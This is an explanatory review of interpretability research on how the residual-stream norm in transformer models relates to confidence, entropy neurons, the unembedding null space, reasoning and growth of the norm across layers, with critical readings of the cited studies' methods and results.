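Stolfo and colleagues set out to measure how much of these neurons' influence runs through the normalization scale. They first needed a way to find candidates. For a neuron with output vector w, they computed

LogitVar(w) = variance over all tokens t of (w_t · w) / (‖w_t‖ ‖w‖)

where w_t is token t's row of the unembedding. The quantity inside the variance is a cosine, which is positive if the neuron promotes the token and negative if it suppresses it. A neuron that promotes some tokens and suppresses others has a high variance. If the variance is close to zero, the neuron pushes all logits by similar amounts, or hardly at all, and in both cases the softmax output stays nearly the same. In the last layer of GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues selected six neurons that combined a low variance with a large norm.

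Next came the comparison between a free and a frozen scale. Replacing a neuron's activation n with its average n̄ changes the final residual vector to

x′ = x + (n̄ − n)w

and the resulting changes in loss give two quantities:

Total effect = average of |L(x) − L(x′)|

Direct effect = average of |L(x) − L_frozen(x′)|

L is the loss on the actual next token, and L_frozen is the same loss with the scale held at its value for the original x. The fraction of the effect that depends on the scale is 1 − (direct effect / total effect).

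They ran this on 25,600 tokens of C4, a large collection of web text, for the six entropy neurons and 100 random neurons from the same layer. Freezing the scale made no significant difference for the random neurons but a substantial one for the entropy neurons, whose direct effect was in some cases only a small fraction of the total.

This answers the first of Gurnee and colleagues' reservations. The comparison is between the activation the model produced on real text and the neuron's average, so the neurons do change predictions through the scale in normal use. However, the formulas measure loss, which can change without a change in confidence. In a separate test on 4,000 tokens with Llama 2 7B, Stolfo and colleagues measured entropy directly. Removing certain neurons whose effect depended on the scale changed the model's entropy but rarely changed its top prediction.

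The effect is modest on average text. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing the three strongest such neurons from GPT-2 Medium together lowered entropy by a little over 3% and changed the loss by 0.1%. The three neurons affect confidence much more than accuracy, but they evidently account for a small part of the model's uncertainty.

### The effective null space

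A large vector can pass through the unembedding and barely change the logits. This is surprising because the unembedding has far more outputs than inputs, so it has room to preserve every direction. Stolfo and colleagues analyzed the matrix with a singular value decomposition, which finds 768 mutually perpendicular directions in the residual stream and a singular value for each. The singular value is the factor by which the matrix stretches a vector in that direction.

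The singular values, ordered from largest to smallest, drop sharply to nearly zero at around number 755. About a dozen directions therefore barely affect the logits, and these make up the effective null space. It is called "effective" because the values are not exactly zero, so a long enough v could still affect the logits. Stolfo and colleagues subtracted the vocabulary average from the unembedding before the decomposition, so a direction that raises all logits equally also counts as ignored. This is correct because such a direction doesn't change the probabilities.

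The six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into these directions. To express this as a number, Stolfo and colleagues took the length of a neuron's output vector within the bottom k singular directions and divided it by the vector's full length:

ρ = ‖V₀ᵀw‖ / ‖w‖

V₀ is the matrix of those k directions. With k = 12, a random vector in 768 dimensions would have a ρ of about √(12/768), or 0.125. In the last layer, the effects of the neurons with the highest ρ also depended most on the normalization scale. This supports the proposed mechanism, because ρ is calculated from the weights alone, while measuring the dependence on the scale requires running the model.

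Stolfo and colleagues suspected that training leaves a dozen directions unused by the output because of dropout, which sets randomly chosen entries of a vector to zero during training. Training with dropout favors storing information redundantly, which could make the unembedding's rows partly dependent on one another. They compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training had applied dropout to the residual stream. The unembedding of the version with dropout had generally lower singular values, and the difference was greatest for the ten or so smallest. They infer that dropout encourages entropy neurons, but the comparison shows only that it enlarges the space in which such neurons could write.

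### Differences between models

Stolfo and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B. They defined the null space as the bottom 1% of singular directions, or 40 of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. Every model had a group of last-layer neurons that wrote mainly into that space.

In GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B, about 80% of the entropy neurons' effect on the loss depended on the normalization scale, compared with only about 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. Most of the effect in Pythia and Gemma must therefore come from changing the logits directly, which makes these neurons less like a temperature. Stolfo and colleagues suggest that architecture and training settings may explain the difference, but they did not test which ones. The samples for Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were also fairly small, at 30 sequences of 256 tokens each.

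The choice of normalization does not seem to determine whether the effect is strong, since it is strong in both Llama 2, which uses RMSNorm, and GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm. The Llama 2 result is particularly useful because the model's RMSNorm has no bias, so the rescaling is close to a pure temperature.

### Hedging against confident mistakes

Neuron 11.2378 is one of the strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. To see when it matters, Stolfo and colleagues clipped its activation, resetting it to its average whenever it rose above the average. They compared the loss on individual tokens with and without clipping.

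The neuron had slightly increased the loss when the model was right, but had prevented a much larger loss when the model was confidently wrong. In one C4 text, the model confidently but incorrectly predicts "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron activates and limits the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in Llama 2 7B, 31.3228, showed the same pattern. Clipping it lowered entropy, reduced the loss on correct predictions and increased the loss on incorrect ones.

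The three-token example shows why such hedging can reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right token. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.41 raises the loss by 0.12 if the top token is right, but lowers it by 1.05 if the bottom token is right. If the right token were always one of these two, the higher temperature would lower the average loss whenever the bottom one was right more than about a tenth of the time. A model that is overconfident at certain positions can therefore reduce its loss there by lengthening v.

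### Confidence in repeated text

Entropy neurons also respond to the kind of repeated text on which neuron 23.417 made Pythia 410M more confident. Attention heads called induction heads do much of the copying on such text. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on 100 sequences (the paper's appendix gives 500), each made of 100 C4 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Loss and entropy both fell sharply in the second half, as expected. The activations of four of the six entropy neurons also changed substantially there, and entropy neurons showed the largest changes of any neurons in the last layer.

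They then clipped each neuron's activation in the second half to its average from the first half. Clipping 11.2378 reduced entropy by up to a further 70%, so the neuron had been keeping entropy higher at positions where the model was already very confident, presumably as a hedge in case the repetition stopped. Clipping 11.584 or 11.2123 slightly raised entropy, so entropy neurons do not all affect entropy in the same direction.

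The 70% figure is a maximum from an artificial setting. On 1,000 natural C4 sequences that contained a repeated run of six tokens, clipping neuron 11.2378 lowered entropy by up to 20%. Another neuron, 11.2870, mattered more there than in the long repetitions. It fires strongly only during the first few tokens of a repeat, and raises entropy when it does. This makes sense because an early match is weak evidence that the repeat will continue. If a text mentions "Mr. Smith" and later has "Mr." again, the next word may well be a different name.

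#### The link to induction heads

The neurons might have been responding to something else about repeated text, so Stolfo and colleagues also intervened on the induction heads. Attention heads often attend to the first token of a sequence when inactive, so the researchers could effectively switch a head off by forcing it to attend only to that token.

They did this with the three strongest induction heads in GPT-2 Small. Switching off one of them, head 1 in layer 5, reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 in the second half from about 9 to about 4. The other two made little difference on their own, but switching off all three brought the neuron close to its level in the first half. Switching off control heads from the same layers had little effect.

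An induction head could influence neuron 11.2378 through the particular token it copies or through a general signal that copying is happening. To separate the two, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a head's output with its average over repeated text, which removes the information about individual tokens. Doing this to the strongest head lowered the neuron's activation only from about 9 to about 8, which suggests that most of the signal is general.

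It is only part of the explanation, because adding the same average output in the first half, where nothing repeats, did not activate the neuron much. The signal also reaches most of the entropy neurons indirectly. The induction heads' direct contribution to these neurons was often negative, even though switching the heads off lowered the neurons' activation. Attention head 8 in the last layer and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 contributed strongly, so they probably convert the signal. Stolfo and colleagues describe this part of their evidence as preliminary.

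The repeated-text experiment also complicates reading confidence from the norm. Neuron 11.2378 is most active where the model is already confident, and it reduces that confidence by lengthening v. If this effect dominated the norm, the longest vectors would occur at the most confident positions, even though the extra length reduces confidence. Stolfo and colleagues did not report how the total norm changed on repeated text, so it is unclear whether this happens.

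### Evidence from newer models

All of these causal tests used models released between 2019 and early 2024. Later studies include somewhat newer models, but they give less direct evidence about temperature.

In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) searched Pythia 1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B for last-layer neurons with low logit variance and a high ρ. They found candidates in every model, but usually very few. In Phi-1.5 they selected 12, less than 0.2% of the layer. They removed these neurons to see whether the model became more likely to copy false statements from its context. They did not measure entropy or freeze the scale.

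Their candidate entropy neurons in Llama 3 8B had shorter output vectors than other neurons, whereas the entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually long ones. A short vector can still lengthen x if the neuron's activation is high enough, or if v is already large. Without a test that freezes the scale, we cannot tell whether the Llama candidates adjust the temperature or merely write into the same directions.

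Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often changes the model's confidence, and entropy neurons were an obvious candidate for the cause. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base and post-trained versions of several models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In each model, it selected the ten neurons with the lowest logit variance from the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest norms. The selected neurons were mostly the same before and after post-training, and their weights were very similar, so the paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence.

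That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The comparison covers the neurons' weights, but their effect on a prediction also depends on how active they are. Post-training could change earlier layers so that the same neurons fire more or less often, which would change the temperature without changing the output vectors. The selection rule also returns ten neurons for any model, even one without a distinct group of entropy neurons.

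There appears to be no published test of the mechanism on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The arithmetic applies to any model with a final normalization and an effective null space, but how strongly a given model uses the mechanism has to be measured. The gap between roughly 80% in Llama 2 7B and 30% to 40% in Gemma 2B makes it risky to extrapolate from older models to current ones.

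## The view that the norm is a sign of confidence or of effort

The third view treats the norm as a sign of the model's state, whether or not the norm affects the output. Researchers have made two opposite claims of this kind. Some say that long vectors in image classifiers go with confident predictions. In language models, Zhang and colleagues found long vectors where the model was reasoning hard and its next token was uncertain.

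### Longer vectors for familiar images

An image classifier turns a picture into a feature vector h, and its output layer turns h into one logit per class. Many classifiers, including the widely used ResNets, have no normalization between the two. Leaving out the bias, the logits are

z = Wh = ‖h‖ · W(h/‖h‖)

so the norm is exactly an inverse temperature. Suppose that an image gets the logits 4, 2 and 0 for three classes. Making h 50% longer changes them to 6, 3 and 0, and raises the top probability from 87% to 95%.

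Classifiers often mislabel images unlike those in their training data with high confidence. Engineers would like to detect such images using the feature norm, which is the length of the vector that the network computes for an image. According to *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025), Park and colleagues argued in 2023 that this norm is equivalent to a confidence score and is typically smaller for unfamiliar images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) gives the usual explanation. Training with cross-entropy, the loss that language models also use, forces the network to produce long vectors for its training images, and new kinds of images tend to get shorter ones.

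We can work out when training lengthens h. If h grows by a small percentage, the loss changes in proportion to

(mean logit under the predicted probabilities) − (logit of the correct class)

In the example, the mean logit is 3.70. Training lengthens h if the correct class has the logit 4, because a longer h then lowers the loss, and shortens h if the correct class has the logit 2 or 0. For a well-calibrated classifier, the two effects cancel on average. But a classifier that gets almost all its training images right can keep lowering its loss by lengthening their vectors. This may be why the pattern is clear in some networks and not in others. Müller and Hein point out that Park's evidence came mostly from simple networks trained for a very long time, and they find that the pattern does not hold generally.

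Their own experiments covered 44 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread of the features. They ran it on both the original vectors and vectors rescaled to length 1, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images. Discarding the norm reduced the average share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 42.5% to 34.9%, and helped in all but three models.

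This shows that the norm misleads one kind of detector, but the norm could still contain information. In SwinV2-B, one of the models that improved most, many unfamiliar images had fairly short vectors, as Park's account predicts. The detector missed them because it tended to accept anything with a short vector.

The norm also varied widely between classes and between images of the same class, so it depends on much more than familiarity. A plain black image can have a short vector because it activates little of the network. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) gives the opposite example, a perfect picture of a cat that a detector flags as unfamiliar because its vector is unusually long.

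### Why the explanation does not carry over

In a language model, the final normalization cancels any stretching of the final residual vector, so lengthening the vector cannot lower the loss. The loss alone therefore gives no reason to expect the correlation between norm and familiarity found in image models, where lengthening the vectors of familiar images does lower the loss.

The norm could still correlate with confidence for other reasons. Müller and Hein mention two proposals from 2024, by Regmi and colleagues and by Haas and colleagues, for classifiers that rescale their features to length 1 during training and use the length before rescaling to judge whether an image is familiar. These classifiers are a closer match for language models, since their training also ignores the length of the vector. The proposals assume that the length is informative anyway, but we would have to measure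 whether long vectors in a language model go with confidence or with uncertainty.

### Finding reasoning features

Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2026) took such measurements in several open models, looking for a sign of how intensively a model is reasoning. They began with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a hidden vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and its weight is the feature's activation. Ideally, each feature represents one recognizable thing, such as a topic or a grammatical role.

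The researchers trained a separate autoencoder for each layer on hidden states from questions in MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning across many subjects. The model answered each question twice, once with written-out reasoning and once directly. The "reasoning features" were those with the highest average activation in the reasoned answers relative to the direct ones.

In Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, the activations of the top five reasoning features stayed fairly low for the first three-quarters of the layers and then rose sharply. The residual stream norm followed the same pattern. In two Llama models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning features stood out only in the last few layers.

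Across all layers, the Spearman rank correlation between the norm and the reasoning features was between 0.84 and 0.88 in the four models tested. (It is 1 when two quantities rank the cases in the same order and −1 when they rank them in opposite orders.) This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the norm usually grows with depth in a pre-norm model and so will correlate with anything else that does. An autoencoder's activations also tend to grow with the norm of the vector it reconstructs, whatever its features represent. Comparing reasoning features with ordinary ones at a single layer would be a stronger test.

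### A theorem that assumes a perpendicular part

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the norm and the reasoning features must be related, under several assumptions:

- The autoencoder's directions are almost perpendicular to one another, and it reproduces hidden vectors almost exactly.
- The average hidden vector of a direct answer is a base vector, which represents the content of the problem. The average for a reasoned answer is the same base vector plus a reasoning vector.
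- The reasoning vector is almost perpendicular to the base vector.
- The autoencoder uses separate features for the two, and the base features are about equally active in both answers.

Let D be the squared norm of the average vector for the reasoned answer minus that of the average vector for the direct answer. Apart from error terms, the total increase in the reasoning features' activations lies between c₁√D and c₂√D, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants.

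This is mostly Pythagoras' theorem, since we can work out the size of the perpendicular addition from the extra length. The assumptions hold roughly in the models that Zhang and colleagues checked. In the last quarter of the layers, the base vector had a length of about 186 and the reasoning vector about 117, with a cosine of 0.057 between them. Their sum has a length of 225, which is 21% more than the base vector's.

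But the argument would work equally well for any other addition. If a model added a perpendicular vector whenever it wrote in French, its hidden vectors would be longer in French too. The theorem shows that reasoning can lengthen a vector, but we can't infer from a long vector that the model is reasoning. The theorem is also about the length of the average vector over a whole answer, not the average length of the individual vectors. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so two answers could have equally long vectors at every token and still have averages of different lengths.

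### Longer vectors where the next token is uncertain

The result most relevant to confidence is the correlation Zhang and colleagues measured between the norm in the last quarter of the layers and the entropy of the model's final output. They chose entropy because earlier research had linked high-entropy tokens to critical steps in reasoning, where several continuations are plausible. They also compared the norm with other measures, including the entropy of a prediction decoded directly from an intermediate layer.

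| Model | Correlation of norm with final entropy | Correlation of intermediate entropy with final entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.64 | −0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | −0.32 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.67 | −0.28 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 0.52 | −0.35 |

Here a longer vector goes with less confidence, the reverse of the claim about image classifiers. The relationship is fairly strong, but the squared correlations show that the norm accounts for only 27% to 44% of the variation in the entropy ranks.

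The negative numbers in the last column are odd, because when an intermediate layer is uncertain about the next token, the final output should be uncertain too, especially near the end of the network. A possible explanation is that the formula in the paper's appendix multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding without first applying the final normalization. The logits then grow with the norm, as in an image classifier, so long vectors automatically get low intermediate entropy. Since long vectors also go with high final entropy, the two entropies could easily be negatively correlated. If Zhang and colleagues used the formula as written, this comparison is weak evidence about whether the norm is a better signal than a properly decoded prediction. With the final normalization, intermediate entropy at the last layer would be identical to final entropy.

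We would expect the positive correlation in the middle column if the norm acts as a temperature and varies mainly because of the ignored part v. However, Zhang and colleagues measured the whole vector, so we do not know how much of the variation came from v. The kind of text could also explain the correlation. In a late layer of Qwen3-8B, the tokens with the longest vectors were often words such as "if", "but" and "so". These words tend to appear where an argument could go in several directions, and the next token would be hard to predict there even if the norm had no effect on the logits.

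### Two explanations that predict opposite signs

Zhang and colleagues suggest that some vectors are long for the same reason as in image classifiers. They argue that tokens critical for a correct continuation need a larger gap between the right logit and the others, and that training produces this gap by lengthening the hidden state. If this were the main cause of differences in the norm, long vectors should go with confident predictions and low entropy, but the correlations they report have the opposite sign.

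An appendix offers a way to reconcile the two. For a hidden state h and a correct next token k, it gives the gradient of the loss as

∂L/∂h = Σⱼ (pⱼ − 1[j = k]) eⱼ

where eⱼ is the output embedding of token j, and 1[j = k] equals 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. This gradient is large when the model gives the correct token a low probability. Difficult tokens, including those that hold an argument together, therefore receive strong updates during training. Zhang and colleagues propose that these updates lengthen the hidden states, so that the norm ends up as a record of how hard the model had to be pushed to learn each token.

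The formula leaves out the final normalization. Kanavalau and colleagues showed that with normalization included, the gradient is perpendicular to h. A small step along the gradient therefore changes the direction of h but barely increases its length. Many such steps might add up to a larger increase, but training adjusts the model's weights, not the hidden states, so this would need to be tested.

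The argument has a problem even without normalization, because a large gradient can shorten a vector as well as lengthen it. By the earlier calculation, training shortens h when the correct token's logit is below the mean, as it usually is for a token that is hard to predict. Training starts to lengthen h only after the model has learned to favour the token.

The explanation is also hard to test as it stands, because it allows long vectors both for tokens that are easy for the model to predict and for tokens that used to be hard. It is therefore compatible with either a positive or a negative correlation.

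### Thinking and direct answers compared

The norm was also higher when the models reasoned than when they answered directly. In Qwen3-8B, it was higher at layer 34 throughout the response. In Qwen3-4B, it was higher across the layers, and the gap was wider in the later ones.

The two kinds of answer contain different text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. A reasoned answer is longer and has more connecting words, which often have large norms in late layers. To separate effort from wording, one could give the model the same text in both modes and compare the norms token by token.

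In Qwen3-8B, the ratio of the last layer's norm to the first layer's was highest on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, which suggests a link with difficulty. However, sudden spikes in the norm were tallest and rarest on the school-level mathematics problems of GSM8K and GSM-Plus, and smaller but more frequent on tests of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the norm reflects a mixture of factors rather than a single scale of effort.

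### Shrinking the longest vectors

To find out whether long vectors matter for reasoning, Zhang and colleagues intervened on them. In the last quarter of the layers, they multiplied any hidden state whose norm exceeded a threshold by 0.1. For comparison, they did the same to an equal proportion of randomly chosen states. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K with 5% of the states in each of these layers shrunk. (It omits Qwen3-32B because the published scores for random shrinking appear to be in the wrong columns.)

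| Model | No intervention | Random states shrunk | Longest states shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.0% | 45.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 95.4% | 70.4% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 75.6% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.1% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 88.3% | 85.9% | 80.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 94.3% | 88.9% | 82.7% |

Shrinking the longest states did more damage in every model, although the difference was much smaller in the two Llama models. Zhang and colleagues also give the example of a word problem about three friends sharing money. With 271 random tokens affected, the model's text was full of stray symbols and foreign words, but it still reached the right answer of $120. When the change affected only 91 of the tokens with the longest states, the text broke down into fragments before the model had solved the problem.

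They take this as strong causal evidence that the norm is tied to reasoning. But in a pre-norm model, multiplying a hidden state x by 0.1 also makes the next layer's update count ten times as much relative to everything the model has computed so far. The layer normalizes its input, so it reads practically the same vector as before and computes the same update a. Instead of x + a, the stream becomes 0.1x + a, which points in the same direction as x + 10a.

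Suppose x has length 100 and the update has length 20, at right angles to x. Normally, the update turns the stream by 11 degrees. After the intervention, x has length 10 and the same update turns the stream by 63 degrees. Later layers then receive a badly distorted vector, and so do later tokens that attend to this position. By contrast, shrinking only the output of the last layer would leave the logits unchanged.

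Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy rather than entropy, so their experiment does not test whether the norm acts as a temperature, nor was it meant to. They found that distorting the stream is more harmful at positions with long vectors than at random ones. This may be because the model makes important choices there, because the intervention turned those vectors by a larger angle, or both. The angle depends on how large the next updates are compared with x. Turning the vectors at random positions by the same angle would separate these explanations. Another useful control would be to shrink the states at high-entropy positions, to see whether the norm identifies anything that entropy does not.

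### Using the norm to improve answers

Zhang and colleagues then used the norm to improve performance in three ways. The first method runs the same layer again on its own output where the norm peaks. The second stores earlier states with large norms and adds a similar one to the current state. The third generates several answers and chooses one by its norms. They report an average relative gain of 4.51% across all benchmarks, and 9.13% on hard reasoning tasks such as AIME.

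A relative gain is a percentage of the original score. For example, rerunning layers raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70%, a relative gain of almost 17%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain is three more correct answers, averaged over eight runs.

Choosing between finished answers is the most direct test of the norm as a signal, because it does not change the model's computation. The main text defines an answer's score as the sum of its norms over all tokens and over the layers from one-third of the way up. This favours long answers. If two answers have the same average norm but one has 1,000 tokens and the other 2,000, the longer answer gets twice the score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the high total norms on difficult benchmarks partly to longer responses.

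The paper's appendices define the score differently. One adds up the heights of the norm's peaks in the last third of the answer, using only the deepest quarter of the layers. Another counts the peaks and divides by the number of tokens, which removes the direct advantage of length. On Qwen3-4B, the per-token count and the plain sum performed about equally well. Both scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, and the sum was slightly ahead on five of the other six benchmarks. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the paper does not compare the method with choosing the longest answer, so we cannot tell how much length explains.

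Some of the baselines are also inconsistent. In the table of selection results, R1-Distill-Llama-8B improves from a baseline of 39.8% to 42.3% on MMLU-Pro. Another table lists 59.3% and 60.3% for the same model, method and benchmark. The relative gain is 6.4% in the first table and 1.8% in the second.

Using the norm to choose answers lowered scores on factual questions. On NQ-Open, a test of short factual answers, Qwen3-4B fell from 28.8% to 26.8% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B fell from 23.2% to 22.1%. The other two methods also lowered both models' scores. Zhang and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning leads the models to overthink facts that they should simply recall. That could explain why the methods that alter the computation lower scores, but selection adds no reasoning to an answer. Its lower scores suggest that wrong answers to this kind of question tend to have higher norms. So even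 if the norm measures effort, we would need to know the type of task before using it to judge whether an answer is correct.

### Norms in confidence estimators

Other estimators combine norms with many other measurements, which makes the norm's contribution hard to see. The error detector mentioned earlier, from *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, is one example. Liang and colleagues describe a broader family of methods that train a probe on the hidden state itself, which contains both the direction and the length of the vector. A probe's success at predicting errors shows that length was useful only if the same probe does worse on vectors rescaled to a common length.

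Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in One Round*, estimate whether an answer is correct from 70 measurements of a sequence of hidden states. One measurement, the centroid norm, is the length of the average of all the vectors in the sequence. Yang and colleagues get these vectors from the last layer of BERT, after passing the question and the answer through it. They don't use hidden states from the model that wrote the answer, because these are usually unavailable for commercial models accessible only over the internet.

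The centroid norm therefore cannot show how long the answering model's own vectors were, and it may not be a good measure of the length of BERT's vectors either. BERT has a post-norm design, so its final vectors differ little in length. Their average gets shorter as their directions vary more, so the centroid norm mainly measures how varied the directions are.

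## Does norm growth across layers explain rising confidence?

In a pre-norm model, the norm of the residual stream usually grows from one layer to the next. The model's prediction often becomes more confident over the same layers, so the growing norm might be causing the rise in confidence. Whether this is possible depends on how we read a prediction from an intermediate layer, especially how we handle the normalization scale.

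### How fast the norm grows

The clearest measurements come from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers if we count each attention layer and the MLP after it as one. Over dozens of prompts, the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41. That makes the stream almost five times as long over those 36 layers, and the same rate over all 48 would make it 8.3 times as long. (The figures leave out the first token, whose norm behaves differently.)

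In most of the OPT, GPT-Neo and Pythia models in the same comparison, the norm also grows exponentially over long stretches of layers. In GPT-2 Small and the even smaller DistilGPT2, the growth rate rises with depth. In some Pythia models, the norm falls in the last two layers.

In a newer model, Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that the norm grew rapidly across layers on ten GSM8K mathematics problems (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*). *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which deeper models of the same width had higher variance in the last layer's output. When a vector's entries average zero, its variance is its squared norm divided by its width d, so the deeper models also had larger norms.

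### Why the norm grows

The growth rate depends on the length and direction of the updates. If every layer adds an update of the same length at right angles to the stream, the squared norm rises by the same amount per layer, and the norm grows with the square root of the depth. If the updates instead point along the stream, the norm grows in proportion to the depth. Exponential growth requires updates that get longer as the stream does.

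Theory alone does not settle which of these to expect. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives a variance that rises linearly with depth in pre-norm models, so the norm grows as the square root of depth. Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, prove only that the variance grows at least linearly and at most exponentially. In their formula, each layer multiplies the variance σ² by about 1 + 1/σ, which gives σ² + σ. Taken literally and ignoring the unknown constants, this means σ rises by slightly less than one half per layer, so the norm grows in proportion to depth. The exponential growth in the paper's abstract is the proof's upper bound.

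The residual stream norm in GPT-2 XL does grow exponentially with depth, so later layers must write longer updates. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a possible reason. After L independent updates of length 1, the stream has a length of about √L. To overwrite what is there, the next layer must write an update about that long, which makes the stream longer still for later layers.

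The study that reported the GPT-2 XL measurements favours a related explanation. To delete a component from the stream, a layer has to write the exact negative of that component. But the layer reads only a normalized copy of the stream, which does not show the component's actual length. It is easier to leave the old component alone and write new information 4.5% larger than the previous layer did. At this rate, an old update loses half its relative size in about 16 layers.

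If this is right, the growth should be built into the weights, and it largely seems to be. The weight matrices of GPT-2 XL's attention heads grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention output. When the MLPs receive random normalized vectors instead of real ones, their outputs still grow exponentially between layers 30 and 43. However, the norms of the individual MLP matrices don't grow at the expected rate, and the random vectors activate about four times as many neurons as real ones.

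Some of the growth may come from the learned gain of each layer's input normalization. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* suggests this explanation because developers often exempt these gains from weight decay. The GPT-2 XL measurements cannot separate the effect of the gains from that of the weights, because the gains were merged into the weights.

None of this shows that the growth exists to make old information fade. One objection is that exponential growth needs no purpose, since any process that repeats similar steps tends to amplify or shrink its input exponentially. Another is that the norm in Pythia models can fall in the last two layers, so those layers must be cancelling part of the stream, perhaps because the model has learned to predict the normalization scale well enough to do so. Others attribute the fall to Pythia's different tokenizer and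 unembedding. Nobody in that discussion tested either explanation.

Some evidence suggests that old information does fade. In one experiment, each layer of GPT-2 XL could read only the outputs of the most recent k layers. With k = 1, the loss was almost 9. It fell towards the normal value of 3.14 as k increased, and fell fastest between k = 10 and k = 25. These results exaggerate the fading somewhat, because a limit of 25 doesn't affect the first 25 layers, which have no older outputs to exclude.

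### Growth that does not change the prediction

An update that points along the residual stream must be 4.5% as long as the stream to lengthen it by 4.5%. An update at right angles must be about 30% as long, because √(1 + 0.30²) is about 1.045. Updates at right angles would have to be much longer than those in GPT-2 XL to produce the observed growth, so the model's updates must point partly along the stream.

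The component along the stream only stretches it, so this part of the growth is invisible to the output from the start.

Csordás and colleagues' measurements in Llama 3.1 70B raise the same issue. They computed the cosine between each layer's update and the stream it was added to. In much of the first half of the model the cosine was negative, which they interpret as erasing features. Around the middle it turned positive, which they interpret as strengthening features that are already there. (The stream can still grow when the cosine is negative. With a cosine of −0.1, it grows as long as the update has more than a fifth of the stream's length.)

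A layer that strengthens the residual stream can affect the prediction only if it strengthens some features more than others. A positive cosine between its update and the stream doesn't show how unevenly it strengthens them, because the cosine measures only the component along the stream.

### Shorter vectors without worse predictions

Sun and colleagues blame norm growth for the weakness of late layers. They measured the angle by which the stream turns between layers, averaged over 256,000 tokens. In DeepSeek-7B, the angle fell below 36 degrees after layer 18, and in the last third of Llama 2 13B it was close to zero. Removing any one of the later layers usually had little effect on the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

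Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalized input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so that later layers add shorter updates to the residual stream. In a model with 130 million parameters, the variance in the last layer reached 175 with ordinary normalization and about 25 with scaling. The square root of that ratio is about 2.6, so the vectors were about 2.6 times shorter with scaling.

The scaled models predicted slightly better at every size. If confidence required a long final vector, they should have had trouble giving a high probability to the right token.

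| Model size | Perplexity, ordinary | Perplexity, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| 130M | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250M | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350M | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1B | 17.02 | 15.71 |

In the smallest model, the (geometric) average probability of the right token rose from 3.7% to 3.9%. The comparison does not show that shortening the vector caused the improvement, because the scaling also changes every layer's input. Late layers also may not benefit in particular. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that, on three measures, LayerNorm Scaling made no discernible difference to the use of later layers.

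### The logit lens and the tuned lens

To see how confidence develops, we need a prediction from each layer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the standard method, the logit lens, in 2020. With h for the residual stream after layer ℓ, it computes

p = softmax(W_U · Norm(h))

where Norm is the model's own final normalization. The result is the prediction that the model would make if all later layers added nothing to the stream.

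The method assumes that intermediate layers represent the next token in a form the unembedding can decode, but often they do not. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens favours certain tokens in GPT-Neo 2.7B until the very end of the network. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction in more than half the layers is often the token that the model has just read. Low entropy in those layers is therefore weak evidence that the model is confident about the next token.

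The tuned lens corrects for such differences with a matrix A and vector b for each layer, and decodes Ah + b instead of h. Researchers train A and b so that the decoded prediction matches the model's final output as closely as possible. In BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens.

The correction can make the tuned lens's predictions depend on the norm of h, even though a final normalization follows. Doubling h doubles Ah but not b, which changes the direction of their sum. In the logit lens, doubling h leaves the prediction unchanged, apart from the effect of the tiny ε. Because each layer has its own A and b in the tuned lens, training can compensate for average norm growth between layers, but not for differences in norm between tokens at the same layer. The logit lens is therefore simpler to interpret for this purpose, despite its biases.

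### How entropy changes with depth

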